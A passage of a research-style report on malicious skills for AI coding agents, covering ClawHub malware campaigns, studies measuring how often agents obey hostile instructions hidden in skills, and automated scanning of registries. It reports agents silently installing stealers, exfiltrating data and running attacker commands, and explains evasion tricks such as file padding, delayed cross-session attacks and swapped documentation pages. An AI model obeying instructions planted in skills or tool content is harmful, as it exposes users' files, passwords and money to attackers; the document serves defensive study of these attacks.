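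ClawHub later added its own review, which became ClawScan. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) studied attacks that use skill names invented by language models. In a reply to the researchers on 16 May, ClawHub argued that registering a deceptive name was not enough for an attack, because the registry also "enforces automated security reviews, static artifact scanning, and download gating".

The next day, according to Unit 42, an account published two skills that used ClawHavoc's lure. Both posed as macOS assistants for users of TradingView, a site for market charts. Their prerequisite sent the agent to a text-sharing page with an encoded command that installed a data-stealing program. ClawHub's automated audit gave one skill a "Pass" and the other no verdict. Unit 42 dates these results to mid-May, when the skills were probably very new, so the old lure could still get past the checks at publication.

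Unit 42 also found a skill called omnicogg, which was still available in mid-May even though the security company JFrog had publicly disclosed it in March. Its README file began with a malicious command, followed by 22 megabytes of padding. Many scanners skip files that large, and VirusTotal returned a clean verdict.

The TradingView skills used a different server and stealer from the original campaign, so blocking the addresses that Koi had published would not have stopped them. Checking for the lure should have caught both sets of skills, since Koi had documented the same pattern in more than 300 skills.

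### What needed a person, and what a download rule would have stopped

Either a person or an agent could carry out the prerequisite. Koi and Antiy CERT mostly describe users who open the download or paste the command themselves. Trend Micro and Unit 42 describe agents that follow the instructions on their own. None of them reports how many infections happened each way.

Trend Micro tested one of the 39 malicious skills it had found with two models. OpenClaw opened the website named in SKILL.md and read the installation instructions there. What it did next depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it detected the trick and stopped. With the older GPT-4o, it either installed the program silently or kept prompting the user to install it. Trend Micro doesn't say how many times it ran each model, so these results don't give a refusal rate.

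An agent with shell access could therefore carry out every step needed to start the malware on a Mac. The malware then displayed a fake dialog box asking for the user's password, which a person had to type in. Next, it asked for permission to control Finder, the macOS file manager. A person had to grant this too, unless the user had already given OpenClaw that permission. Trend Micro says the theft started after these prompts, and the malware collected and uploaded the files without further help. On Windows, an agent could presumably have unpacked and run the program too, because the instructions included the password for unpacking it.

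If OpenClaw had blocked the agent from running any downloaded program not listed in the skill's install specification, the agent could not have installed the fake prerequisite in any of the 335 ClawHavoc skills, whichever model it used. The rule would also have stopped the TradingView skills, and probably the scheduled jobs, since the updaters registered those as part of the same attack. OpenClaw would have had to enforce the rule on everything the agent starts, including scripts, to catch the line hidden in the Polymarket search code.

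The rule would not have protected a user who pasted the command into their own Terminal, because OpenClaw does not control what happens there. An agent that cannot install the program might ask the user to do it, as GPT-4o did. To prevent this, the agent would have to warn the user about the download instead of passing on the request, or the computer would have to block unapproved programs.

Skills that do harm without downloading a program would also have got through. The rankaj skill stole keys with its own script, and restricting which addresses it could contact would have been a better defence. *ClawdPwned* describes a shopping skill that collects full credit card details and makes purchases by itself, and another skill that plants an attacker's text in the agent's memory.

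Attackers could also adapt by declaring the fake helper in the install specification. The download would then be easier to find, but the rule would allow it unless the user or an administrator also limited which declared downloads could run.

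## Tests of agents that choose and follow hostile skills

When a developer asks a coding agent to add a software library, the agent normally downloads it from the standard public source. An installed skill can change that source without the developer noticing. Abutbul (2026) demonstrated this on Claude Code in *When Your Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies*, written for Prompt Security, part of the security company SentinelOne. In the demonstration, a developer connects Claude Code to an unofficial marketplace and installs a plugin advertised as a "Python Dependency Helper" that keeps libraries pinned and secure.

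Later the developer asks Claude to add httpx, a Python library for making web requests, and to show how to call an outside service. Although the request doesn't mention the plugin, Claude uses the plugin's dependency skill, which directs it to a copy of httpx that the attacker has altered. The library works, the example code runs, and the developer sees only routine messages such as "Installing httpx".

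Abutbul does not name the model or say how often the attack worked, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how likely it is. Because Claude could choose the skill itself, the developer could ask for a library without knowing that a stranger's instructions would determine where it came from, though a developer who had installed a dependency helper might have typed its name for the same request anyway.

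### Why one installation can affect many tasks

The developer installs the plugin once, but the agent decides with each new task whether to use its skills. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies*, which summarizes the demonstration, compares this to compromising the package manager, the program that installs software libraries.

Even a small risk per task adds up. Suppose an agent loads a hostile skill in a fraction p of tasks and then does what the attacker wants with probability f. The risk per task is pf, and if the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful act in n tasks is 1 − (1 − pf)ⁿ. With invented values of 5% for p and 50% for f, the risk is 2.5% per task and about 92% over 100 tasks. The real figure would probably be lower, because a model that refuses a skill once is likely to refuse it again. Turning off autonomous invocation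 would mainly reduce p, whereas most experiments measure f.

A single use of a hostile skill can have lasting effects. In Abutbul's demonstration, the skill also changed the project's list of dependencies so that the altered httpx stayed in place, and removing the plugin alone would not undo that. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a study of malicious skills, describes a real case from ClawHub in which, after one activation, every new session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

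A skill can also put false data or extra requirements into the documents it produces. A later agent may read only those documents and never see the skill that altered them. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) tested several categories of these attacks, and every category included some that succeeded.

### How often agents follow hostile instructions

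In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) added harmful instructions to 23 otherwise legitimate skills and gave agents ordinary tasks to do using those skills. Some instructions, such as one to delete the user's files, would be harmful anywhere. Others were harmful only in some settings. For example, an instruction to upload every finished presentation to a backup server is reasonable if the user's company runs the server, but theft if an attacker does.

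Without guidance on what to trust, agents carried out between 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the context-dependent instructions. Schmotz and colleagues accept that these cases are ambiguous, since an agent that refused every such instruction would be little use. For the plainly harmful instructions, the rates ranged from 8.5% for Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. A warning in the system prompt generally lowered the rates for the ambiguous instructions but did not stop the attacks.

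Agents were easier to exploit when the harmful part was in a script, often because they ran the script without checking it. When the instructions were ones whose harm depended on the setting, attacks succeeded 71.8% of the time with a script and 53.8% with text alone. For plainly harmful instructions, the rates were 62.8% and 53.7%. The paper's text gives an average difference of more than 30 percentage points, but the differences between these rates are only 18.0 and 9.1 points.

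The highest rates come from *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a study with the toll-road company Transurban. The researchers took 471 Linux commands from a public library of attack tests and had six language models each describe every command as a routine development step. Each of the resulting 2,826 hostile skills told the agent to run its command as a required check before starting work.

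Yang and colleagues tested two coding agents, Gemini CLI running Gemini 3 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen Code running Qwen3-Coder-Plus. Both could act without asking for approval. In every run, the agent had 120 seconds to build a simple web app. The attack succeeded in 95.5–96.1% of runs on Gemini CLI and 71.6–74.0% on Qwen Code. The lower figure in each range counts runs that at least two of three language models judged successful from the transcripts. The higher figure adds runs the majority missed, in which the agent clearly committed to running the command.

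A run counted as a success if the agent announced that it would run the command, even if it never did, so the percentages measure stated intentions. Yang and colleagues could confirm that the command had run in only one of 5,629 completed runs. They attribute this, perhaps rightly, to the time limit and a restrictive sandbox, which typically cut the agent off before the command finished.

The Qwen Code figure is also less certain than its narrow range suggests. Used alone, the three judges would have given figures of 22.4%, 72.3% and 94.8%. They disagreed because Qwen Code often mentioned the compulsory check and then moved on without clearly committing to it. One of the researchers labelled a sample of the disputed runs by hand, which led to an estimate of 70.9%.

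When the attack failed, it was seldom because the agent was cautious. The agents explicitly recognised a danger in 1.99% of all runs. In about half of the failed attacks on Qwen Code, the agent never mentioned the check. Qwen Code resisted some kinds of command better than others, such as those that sent data out of the system. These commands succeeded 38.5% of the time on Qwen Code and 95.5% of the time on Gemini CLI.

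The rates that Yang and colleagues report may overstate the risk in everyday use, where the agent may never open the skill, the user may have to approve the command, and the command may fail. The prompt also told the agent to read through the whole directory and find out which skills were available, so the experiment did not test whether the agent would choose the skill itself. Yang and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound because real attackers could use more elaborate disguises. The disguise they used, a compulsory check before work, is realistic, since it closely resembles the false prerequisites that *MalSkillBench* found in 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub.

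### Stricter tests and newer models

*SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if harm occurred. After each run, a program checked the test environment for harm, such as private data that had reached an address the attacker controlled. Of the attacks, 687 were designed to cause harm in the same session in which the agent used the skill. These succeeded in 81.4% of runs with GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and 27.4% with Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. These were the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study, but both companies have since released newer ones.

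Part of Opus 4.7's advantage came from runs in which it never used the hostile file. When Ning and colleagues counted only runs in which the agent used the file, the attack's success rate against Opus 4.7 rose from 27.4% to 41.3%. If the attack could succeed only when the agent used the file, Opus 4.7 must have used it in about two-thirds of runs (27.4 divided by 41.3). The same calculation gives about 95% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 was therefore more resistant even when it used the file, but its advantage was smaller than in the overall rates.

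Another 192 attacks did no visible harm in the first session but changed the skill's files, then caused harm when a later task used the skill again. These succeeded in 65.6% of runs with GPT-5.5 and 9.4% with Opus 4.7. Splitting the attack across two sessions made it harder to recognise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly refused 25.3% of the single-session attacks but only 2.1% of the delayed ones. The user may not notice the attack either, because the agent also finished the user's own task in, on average, 48.1% of successful single-session attacks.

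These three studies used hostile skills created for the experiment. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) instead used 263 risky skills from public marketplaces. Slightly more than half were malicious in any setting. The rest could be safe with the user's clear permission, but became risky if the agent trusted the skill and went beyond what the user had asked for. Thirteen models took unsafe actions in about 17% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and the product it ran in.

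All four studies include Gemini 3 Flash in Gemini CLI, so their results for the same model and product can be set side by side:

| Study | Hostile content | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmotz and colleagues | Plainly harmful instruction in a legitimate skill | Agent carried out the instruction | 62.2% |
| Schmotz and colleagues | Instruction that may or may not be harmful | Agent carried out the instruction | 79.0% |
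| Yang and colleagues | Attack command presented as a compulsory check | Agent said it would run the command, or ran it | 95.5–96.1% |
| Ning and colleagues | Attack built into the skill's normal work, single session | Harm had occurred by the end of the run | 63.8% |
| Liu, Hui and colleagues | Risky skill from a public marketplace | Agent took the unsafe action | 43.7% |

The rate for one model in one product ranges from 44% to 96%, depending on the attack and the definition of success, so figures for different models can't be compared across studies.

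Even the gap between two models can nearly disappear from one study to another. In *SkillHarm*, the single-session attacks succeeded in 86.3% of runs with GPT-5.4 and 52.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a gap of 34 percentage points. In *OpenSkillRisk*, which ran both models in the same products, the rates were 19.4% and 17.9%. A likely reason is that Ning and colleagues had an AI agent revise their attacks to look less suspicious, while many of the marketplace skills were easier to recognise. No model in any of the four studies was reliably safe, but the risk depends heavily on how well the attacker hides the instruction.

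### Can a description win the agent's choice?

These studies mostly begin with a skill that the agent will probably use. For their single-session attacks, Ning and colleagues chose files that agents had opened in at least 30% of normal runs. *SkillJect* (2026) starts after the agent has selected the skill. To learn what risk autonomous invocation adds, researchers also have to study how agents select skills.

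*Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) tested whether a skill's description can sway an agent's choice, using 100 skills from ClawHub. Each skill had four copies, each with one sentence added to its description. The sentence exaggerated what the skill could do, told the agent to prefer it, claimed that its author actively maintained it, or called it trustworthy. An agent then received a task that suited the skill and had to choose between the original and a copy. Across 2,000 trials for each of four models, the agent chose the copy 77.6% of the time on average, compared with about half the time for an agent with no preference.

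The result shows that wording can decide between equally good skills, but not that a worse skill can beat a better one, because each copy worked exactly like the original. The agent also always had two suitable skills to choose from. In real use there may be only one or none, and the agent can carry on without loading any. It remains unclear how often a misleading description makes an agent load a skill for a task it doesn't fit, although that would matter most.

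*Skill-Inject* adds some evidence that a skill's description affects whether an attack succeeds. When the attacker could write one sentence of the description as well as an instruction in the body, the average success rate across three models rose from 46.8% to 64.5%, and from 26.1% to 43.7% when the system prompt included a warning. Schmotz and colleagues suggest that a hostile description makes the harmful instruction look like part of the skill's normal behavior. Some of the increase could instead come from agents loading the skill more often, which the experiment did not measure separately. A product that leaves user-only skills out of the list the model sees also prevents their descriptions from influencing the model in either way.

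An attacker may also be able to influence the user's request, because many people copy published prompts. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) studies an attacker who publishes both a skill and reusable prompts, worded so that the prompts lead the agent to the skill. Neither text explicitly tells the agent which skill to choose. The attack needs a user who has installed the skill and reuses one of the prompts, so it reaches fewer people than a misleading description. The study tests only whether the agent selects the skill, not whether harm follows.

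### Would naming the skill reduce harm?

None of these studies tested the same hostile skills and tasks both when the agent chose the skill and when the user named it, and a search found no study that did. The benefit of requiring a user command is therefore an inference.

Requiring the user to name a skill in a command should reduce p, since the agent could no longer open a skill the user hadn't named. There is less reason to expect a lower f, because the agent reads the same text either way. Schmotz and colleagues varied the user's task while keeping the skill and the harmful instruction fixed, and found no significant difference in how often the attack succeeded. They didn't test the effect of naming the skill, but their result suggests that the user's request matters little once the agent has read the instruction. A command might even raise f, because the agent could take the skill's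 text as something the user had specifically asked for.

A useful experiment would include many tasks that don't need the hostile skill, as well as some that do. It would count harmful acts across all tasks, not just those in which the agent loaded the skill. It would also record how often users forgot to name a skill that would have helped, because that is the main drawback of requiring users to invoke skills by command.

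### The case for letting the agent choose

The best argument for autonomous invocation is that users don't have to know which skill fits. Someone with fifty skills won't remember all their names, and may not know that an administrator added one last week for the task at hand. A long task may need a skill only halfway through, when the user is no longer watching. Autonomous invocation can also make an agent safer. If a company writes a skill with its rules for handling customer data, the agent should open it whenever such data comes up, even if the employee forgets to type its name.

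Saving context space is a weaker argument, because a skill that runs only when the user calls it saves just as much, and slightly more if the product leaves the skill's description out of the system prompt.

Critics can accept that autonomous invocation is convenient and still limit it to low-risk skills. The agent could open `meeting-notes` by itself, but the user would have to name any skill that installs software, sends data elsewhere or spends money. This rule would have covered the dependency helper, a type of skill Abutbul describes as highly privileged because it decides where packages come from.

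It is hard to tell which skills are low-risk. If the product relies on a skill's description, an attacker can describe a hostile skill as low-risk. In *Skill-Inject*, the instruction to upload documents to an outside server was in a skill for making presentations, the kind of skill most people would consider harmless. A company could instead allow autonomous invocation only for skills that its own staff have written or reviewed, and require a command for the rest. This would be less convenient, but an attacker could not get around the rule by rewording a description.

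Requiring a typed command may change little for a skill that the user trusts and needs often, because the user would type the command anyway. The requirement should help more with skills that people installed and forgot, and with skills whose descriptions claim tasks they should not handle.

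## Automated scanning of 67,453 skills

A company can have its staff read every skill before allowing its agents to open it, but ClawHub accepts tens of thousands of skills from strangers, so it checks them with software and leaves most of the decision to the user. A May 2026 study shows how that software judged 67,453 skills. Its authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia, whose teams built and run the checks, so they had unusually good data and some interest in the outcome.

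### The case for an open registry

The best argument for automated checks is the number of skills. Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026) reports that the security company ESET had scanned 60,000 different skills by March 2026 and almost 900,000 by May. A person who spent ten minutes on each of ClawHub's 67,453 skills would need about six years of full-time work to check them all, and authors would have published new versions long before then.

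A scanner can check a skill on the day it appears and every day after that. When the registry blocks a malicious skill, it protects all users, including the many who would never open SKILL.md. ClawHub also shows scan results on the skill's page and lets authors appeal false alarms, according to PCQuest's *AI agent skills are quietly becoming a major security risk*.

Closing the registry with a strict allowlist would also block useful skills that nobody has reviewed. Many skills serve a small group, such as the users of one note-taking app, and reviewers are unlikely to get to them. Programmers still use PyPI, which accepts Python packages from almost anyone and removes malicious ones when it finds them. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* describes tightly controlled environments as the only real countermeasure, but adds that they are the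 opposite of what OpenClaw is for.

This design works with imperfect scanners if they catch most malicious skills and users get useful warnings about the rest. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, called the VirusTotal checks "one layer" of several.

### What the scanners inspect

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of three scanners on the latest version of every public skill on ClawHub on 31 May. It counted a skill as flagged by a scanner if that scanner labelled it suspicious or malicious.

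| Scanner | What it inspects | What it tends to miss | Skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files and web addresses, using about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services | Harmful intent in plain language, excessive access | 5,225 (7.7%) |
| Static analysis | Patterns in text and code, such as dangerous commands, exposed keys and untrusted download sources | What the skill is for, and whether the user would expect the behavior | 4,434 (6.6%) |
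| SkillSpector | Instructions, declared capabilities and metadata, partly with a language model | Known malware, and code it has not seen | 32,856 (48.7%) |

None of the three fully observes what an agent does when it uses the skill.

SkillSpector flags so many skills because it looks for powerful capabilities as well as signs of abuse. Its most common finding concerned least privilege in the tools a skill expects the agent to use. Koc and colleagues call the findings advisories and don't treat them as accusations.

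ClawScan, ClawHub's review system, then passes the scanners' findings to a language model (GPT-5.5 in 99.6% of cases), along with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history. The model rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious and assigns a confidence level. It can override a scanner. Of the 5,225 skills that VirusTotal flagged, it rated 1,847 clean.

The ratings don't closely match the everyday meanings of the words. One skill rated "clean" copies meeting notes to local files using the login of the user's desktop app. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but the skill is open about what it does. A Roku TV controller written by a known OpenClaw maintainer was rated "suspicious" because it could also take commands through Telegram, a feature its author had not properly disclosed. The "malicious" rating covers more than malware. ClawScan gave it to a browser tool that openly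 promised to get past websites' bot detection, although the tool might not harm the person who installs it.

### The verdicts

ClawScan rated 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. The table shows how many skills in each group the scanners had flagged.

| ClawScan verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
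| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

A language model produced these verdicts, so they are not ground truth, and the 0.3% is not an estimate of how many skills on ClawHub are malicious. Koc and colleagues warn that using a different model could move many skills between clean and suspicious. People have independently confirmed some of the malicious skills, but the published data omit those human labels. The data also cover only skills that were public on one day, so they presumably exclude many that ClawHub had already removed.

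The model's agreement with SkillSpector does not confirm that either is right, because SkillSpector also relies partly on a language model and ClawScan sees SkillSpector's findings before giving a verdict. ESET called about 25,000 of the nearly 900,000 skills it scanned suspicious, or less than 3%, while ClawScan called 37.8% suspicious. ESET scanned a different collection, but a gap that large probably comes mostly from different definitions of "suspicious".

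### How far the scanners disagree

Koc and colleagues studied disagreement between scanners because they could measure it without knowing which skills are malicious. Between them, the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and 468 skills were flagged by all three.

Static analysis and SkillSpector both flagged 10.4% of the skills that at least one of them flagged. The figure was 9.4% for VirusTotal and SkillSpector, and 6.5% for VirusTotal and static analysis. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the pairs scored between 0.045 and 0.082.

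These percentages make the scanners look more different than they are, because SkillSpector flagged nearly half the registry. Static analysis flagged only 4,434 skills, so its overlap with SkillSpector would have been only 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged every one of them. SkillSpector flagged 79% of those 4,434 skills and 63% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged. The 81.9% figure is high for the same reason, since 26,527 of the 29,153 skills flagged by only one scanner were flagged by SkillSpector.

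VirusTotal and static analysis make a better comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills. Of the 9,073 skills that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 586. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 340. A registry that used just one of them would miss most of what the other flags, though some of those flags are surely false alarms.

The figures for malicious skills need more caution. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of them and SkillSpector only 6.8%. Koc and colleagues say the rates differ because antivirus engines check bundled files for malware, while SkillSpector checks for risky instructions and excessive access. They present this difference as their strongest argument for using several scanners. But they also report that 192 of the 206 malicious skills had no SkillSpector result. SkillSpector flagged all 14 that did have one.

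Oddly, nearly all the malicious skills lack a SkillSpector result, although about 98% of the registry has one. ClawHub may have stopped processing a skill once it had evidence of malware, but Koc and colleagues don't say so. Whatever the reason, the 6.8% is not evidence that SkillSpector misses malicious skills.

The same gap affects the 50 malicious verdicts (24.3%) that had no scanner flag. ClawScan rated these skills malicious because of their origin, metadata or moderation history. SkillSpector flagged every malicious skill for which it had a result, so none of these 50 can have had a SkillSpector result. That left only VirusTotal and static analysis, and neither flagged them. This is still evidence against relying on those two alone, but SkillSpector might have caught some of the 50.

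### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate scanner produces many false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Let π be the share of skills that are malicious, d the share of malicious skills that the scanner detects, and f the share of harmless skills that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged skills that are actually malicious is then

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose that 206 of the 67,453 skills are malicious, and that a scanner detects 87% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It would catch about 179 malicious skills and miss 27. It would also flag about 1,345 harmless skills, so only 12% of its alarms would be correct. The 206 is ClawScan's own count, and the two rates come from separate tests of SkillDetonate, a research tool described below, so none of these inputs measures the accuracy of ClawHub's real scanners.

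The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common malicious skills are. In its first count, during the ClawHavoc campaign, Koi found that 11.9% of ClawHub skills were malicious. At that rate, about 85% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. Blocking every flagged skill could therefore be sensible during an attack but do more harm than good when malicious skills are rare.

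The illustration also gives some support to the open registry. Before scanning, a user who picked a skill at random would get a malicious one about once in 330 tries. If the registry blocked everything the scanner flagged, that would fall to about once in 2,400. But users don't pick at random, and the ClawHavoc attackers copied the kinds of skill people were looking for and inflated their download counts, so the real risk could be much higher than either figure.

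ClawHub warns users about suspicious skills instead of blocking them, to avoid blocking harmless ones. But ClawScan rated 25,504 skills suspicious, more than a third of the registry. Koc and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers routinely ignored or suppressed warnings from security tools. ClawHub's users will probably do the same with warnings this common.

### Checking a skill against its project

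Some flagged skills look less suspicious once a reviewer sees the project they belong to. A skill that reads database passwords is alarming by itself, but less so in the repository of a database tool. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills from ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub, and tested this idea on a small sample of those that scanners had flagged.

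Holzbauer and colleagues found large differences between scanners in March. On ClawHub, VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the skills it had scanned, ClawHub's own reviewer 41.9% and Cisco's scanner 16.7%. On skills.sh, the registry's three scanners flagged between 3.8% and 13.8%. They also compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of these skills, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

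VirusTotal's 36.2% in March is hard to reconcile with its 7.7% in the May study, and neither paper explains the difference. The March figure may include verdicts from VirusTotal's language model, while Koc and colleagues mainly describe its antivirus engines. ClawHub also grew about fourfold in between.

To test the effect of context, Holzbauer and colleagues randomly sampled 3,000 pairs of skill and repository from the skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own, built on GPT-5.3, had rated as high risk. They could download 2,887 of the pairs. A language model then read parts of each repository and judged whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project itself looked malicious. Only 15 of these pairs, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

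The 0.52% is a share of skills that two scanners had already flagged, not of all skills. It also leaves out ClawHub, because ClawHub hosts its skills itself and has no repository to compare them with. We can't use it to work out how many of ClawScan's 25,504 suspicious skills are harmless.

It is also unclear whether the other 99.48% were false alarms. The model read at most three code files from each repository, and only 100 lines of each. Two researchers checked a random sample by hand and judged all 18 repositories that were still online to be benign. But even if 15% of the flagged repositories were malicious, a sample of 18 would have about a 5% chance of containing none. Holzbauer and colleagues accept that a careful attacker could build a project that looks legitimate.

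Attackers soon did something close to this. *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises AIR Security's report on TrojanPony, a campaign that began around July 2026. The attackers copied popular Claude Code skills, kept the original features, added a program that steals passwords, and published the copies as "enhanced" versions. On 26 November one of these copies was still listed on skills.sh, where all three security audits showed a pass. A copy that keeps the original's documentation and features would probably also fit its repository well.

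Repository context is still useful for deciding which alarms to look at first, and it helps most with false alarms from careless but honest authors. The check cost about one cent per skill, or a fifth of that when the researchers could reuse part of the prompt.

Counts of serious problems also need checking before they are treated as counts of attacks. Snyk's count of 76 malicious skills comes from a study of 3,984 skills, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), which found at least one critical problem in 13.4% of them, or about 530. Many of the other problems may be real, since an honest author can leave a dangerous flaw in a skill, but a registry should probably ask that author to fix it instead of banning the account.

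### Harmful instructions and hidden ones

The security company Ox Security examined skills and other software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 26% of the skills it flagged contained prompt injection or similar manipulation of the agent, and 44% told the agent to send data out. None ran code at installation. Ox Security sells protection against such attacks, but its result fits the earlier evidence that a harmless installation is weak evidence of what will happen when the agent uses the skill.

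VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) draws on an analysis of 35,878 skills. Hidden instructions also weaken human review, because reviewers can only judge the instructions they can see.

Researchers have also shown that they can disguise malicious skills well enough to get past most scanners while the skills keep working.

### Watching a skill run

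A team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology responded with SkillDetonate, a tool that assesses a skill by what it does. As Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* (2026) describes, SkillDetonate has an agent run the skill in a sandbox and records system calls, which are requests to the operating system to read a file, start a program or open a network connection. A skill that steals passwords has to read them and send them somewhere, even if its text looks harmless.

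SkillDetonate marks sensitive data when the skill reads it and follows the mark through files, programs, network traffic and the agent's context. If it didn't follow the mark through the context, it would lose track of a password that the model read and repeated in a message at the skill's direction. Some skills write further instructions for the agent during the run. SkillDetonate feeds these back into the same session so that it can observe the later stages of an attack.

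SkillDetonate detected 97% of attacks in a test set made by adding attacks to skills, and 87% of real malicious skills. It wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless skills in the first test. Disguising the skills made little difference in either test. The 87% is the better guide to everyday use, but a registry would also need to know the false-alarm rate on thousands of ordinary skills, many of which read private files and contact outside services for good reasons.

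Some harm would be hard to detect this way. The money-radar skill on ClawHub recommended financial products through its operator's referral links, but its system calls would have looked like those of any skill that downloads a list and writes an answer. A test run also covers only the tasks and remote content used in that run. The sandbox won't record harm that is triggered by a request that wasn't tested, or by a later change to the downloaded list. And if the model in the test refuses a harmful instruction, the skill may pass even though another model would follow it.

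Running every skill also takes far more resources than reading it. Koc and colleagues consider sandbox tests the most accurate signal, but hard to run on a whole registry. A registry could instead run only new skills from unknown publishers and those for which its scanners give conflicting results. In August, the security company Zenity (2026) launched a free service that runs skills in a contained environment, and said it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries that way. Zenity is promoting its own product, and a count of skills found doesn't show how many the service missed.

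### Layered governance and allowlists

Koc and colleagues conclude that registries need "layered governance, not single-scanner allow/block decisions". In their design, antivirus engines look for known malware, static analysis finds dangerous code, and a language model compares a skill's access with its stated purpose. Sandbox tests check how the skill behaves, and people decide disputed cases. The registry would show users the evidence behind a verdict, and cryptographic signatures would establish where the skill came from. ClawHub had not yet introduced signing at the time of the study.

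Their conclusion is more reliable than some of the figures behind it. The missing SkillSpector results weaken the claim that each scanner catches a different kind of malicious skill. But VirusTotal did not flag 56 of the 206 skills that ClawScan rated malicious, and SkillSpector flagged a third of the clean ones, so either would screen skills poorly if used alone.

A clean verdict should therefore not be enough to put a skill on a company's allowlist. An allowlist of every skill that ClawScan rated clean would have 41,743 entries. SkillSpector raised an advisory on 13,633 of them, often because the skill has wide access that it openly declares. A company may accept that access for one skill and one team, but it can't make that decision from a verdict on the skill alone. The list should therefore record what each skill may do as well as its name. It should also record the version, because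 a scan doesn't cover later changes.

A short list also makes scanning more useful. A company that runs the scanner from the illustration above on 50 skills should expect about one false alarm, which somebody can investigate in an afternoon. A reviewer can also read the skills that passed, to look for malicious ones the scanner missed. ClawHub can't do this for 67,453 skills, so a company's review can be more thorough than the registry's even with the same scanners.

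ClawHub leaves suspicious skills available with a warning, while a strict allowlist blocks them until someone has reviewed them. Koc and colleagues did not test which approach works better, and their data can't show it because nobody knows how many of the 25,504 suspicious skills would do harm. A warning may be enough for someone who runs an agent on a spare computer without passwords or private files. If the agent can reach customer records or a payment account, one bad skill can do more harm than the delay in approving many good ones.

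## Skills that turned harmful after they were approved

A skill can change after a reviewer approves it. In 2026, a security company and a thief each got harmless skills listed on skills.sh and later made them harmful. The company's skill contained instructions for agents to read a web page, and the company later replaced that page. The thief edited the skill files themselves. Pinning a skill to a hash can detect changes to its files, but not to an external web page.

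### AIR's brand-landingpage experiment

On 22 June 2026 the security company AIR published an account of an experiment with `brand-landingpage`, a skill it had built. The skill interviews users about their brand, then designs a web page for them with Stitch, a Google tool. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, compared AIR's account with the traces the experiment had left on GitHub. He found that the skill was competently written and contained no malicious lines.

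The skill begins by having the agent connect to Stitch. It directs the agent to read the online documentation for Stitch's SDK (code that lets other programs use Stitch), treat it as the "ground truth", install the SDK if it is missing, and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author could have written all of this for a new and fast-changing tool. The only false detail was the address of the documentation, near the end of the file. The address contained the name Stitch, but AIR owned the domain.

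According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The maintainers merged the pull request (a proposal to add or change files) after a few days. AIR then ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

At first the address led to the real Stitch documentation. Once the skill was widely installed, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR. A criminal could have used the same script to copy any file the agent could access.

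### What outsiders could verify

Anyone can read the skill, and the pull request and its review are also on GitHub. Hoppe found the skill still in the repository on 23 September, three months after AIR's report. A copy on another site, *brand-landingpage*, has the same instructions and the same address.

Some of the clean scans are also public. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an automated audit on skills.sh dated 2 May, rates the skill safe, although it notes that the agent will install the SDK. On 23 April, Gen Agent Trust Hub had passed a skill of the same name in a different repository. That audit described AIR's address, the only thing wrong with the skill, as "the vendor's domain". It is unclear who published that copy.

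Other scanners flagged a very similar skill, though nothing links it to AIR. ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026), a review from 19 April, rates it suspicious with medium confidence, partly because the agent would install the Stitch SDK from a source that the metadata didn't name. Nvidia's SkillSpector flagged it because the agent would install software without asking the user. ClawHub also shows that all 64 antivirus engines on VirusTotal rated the skill clean.

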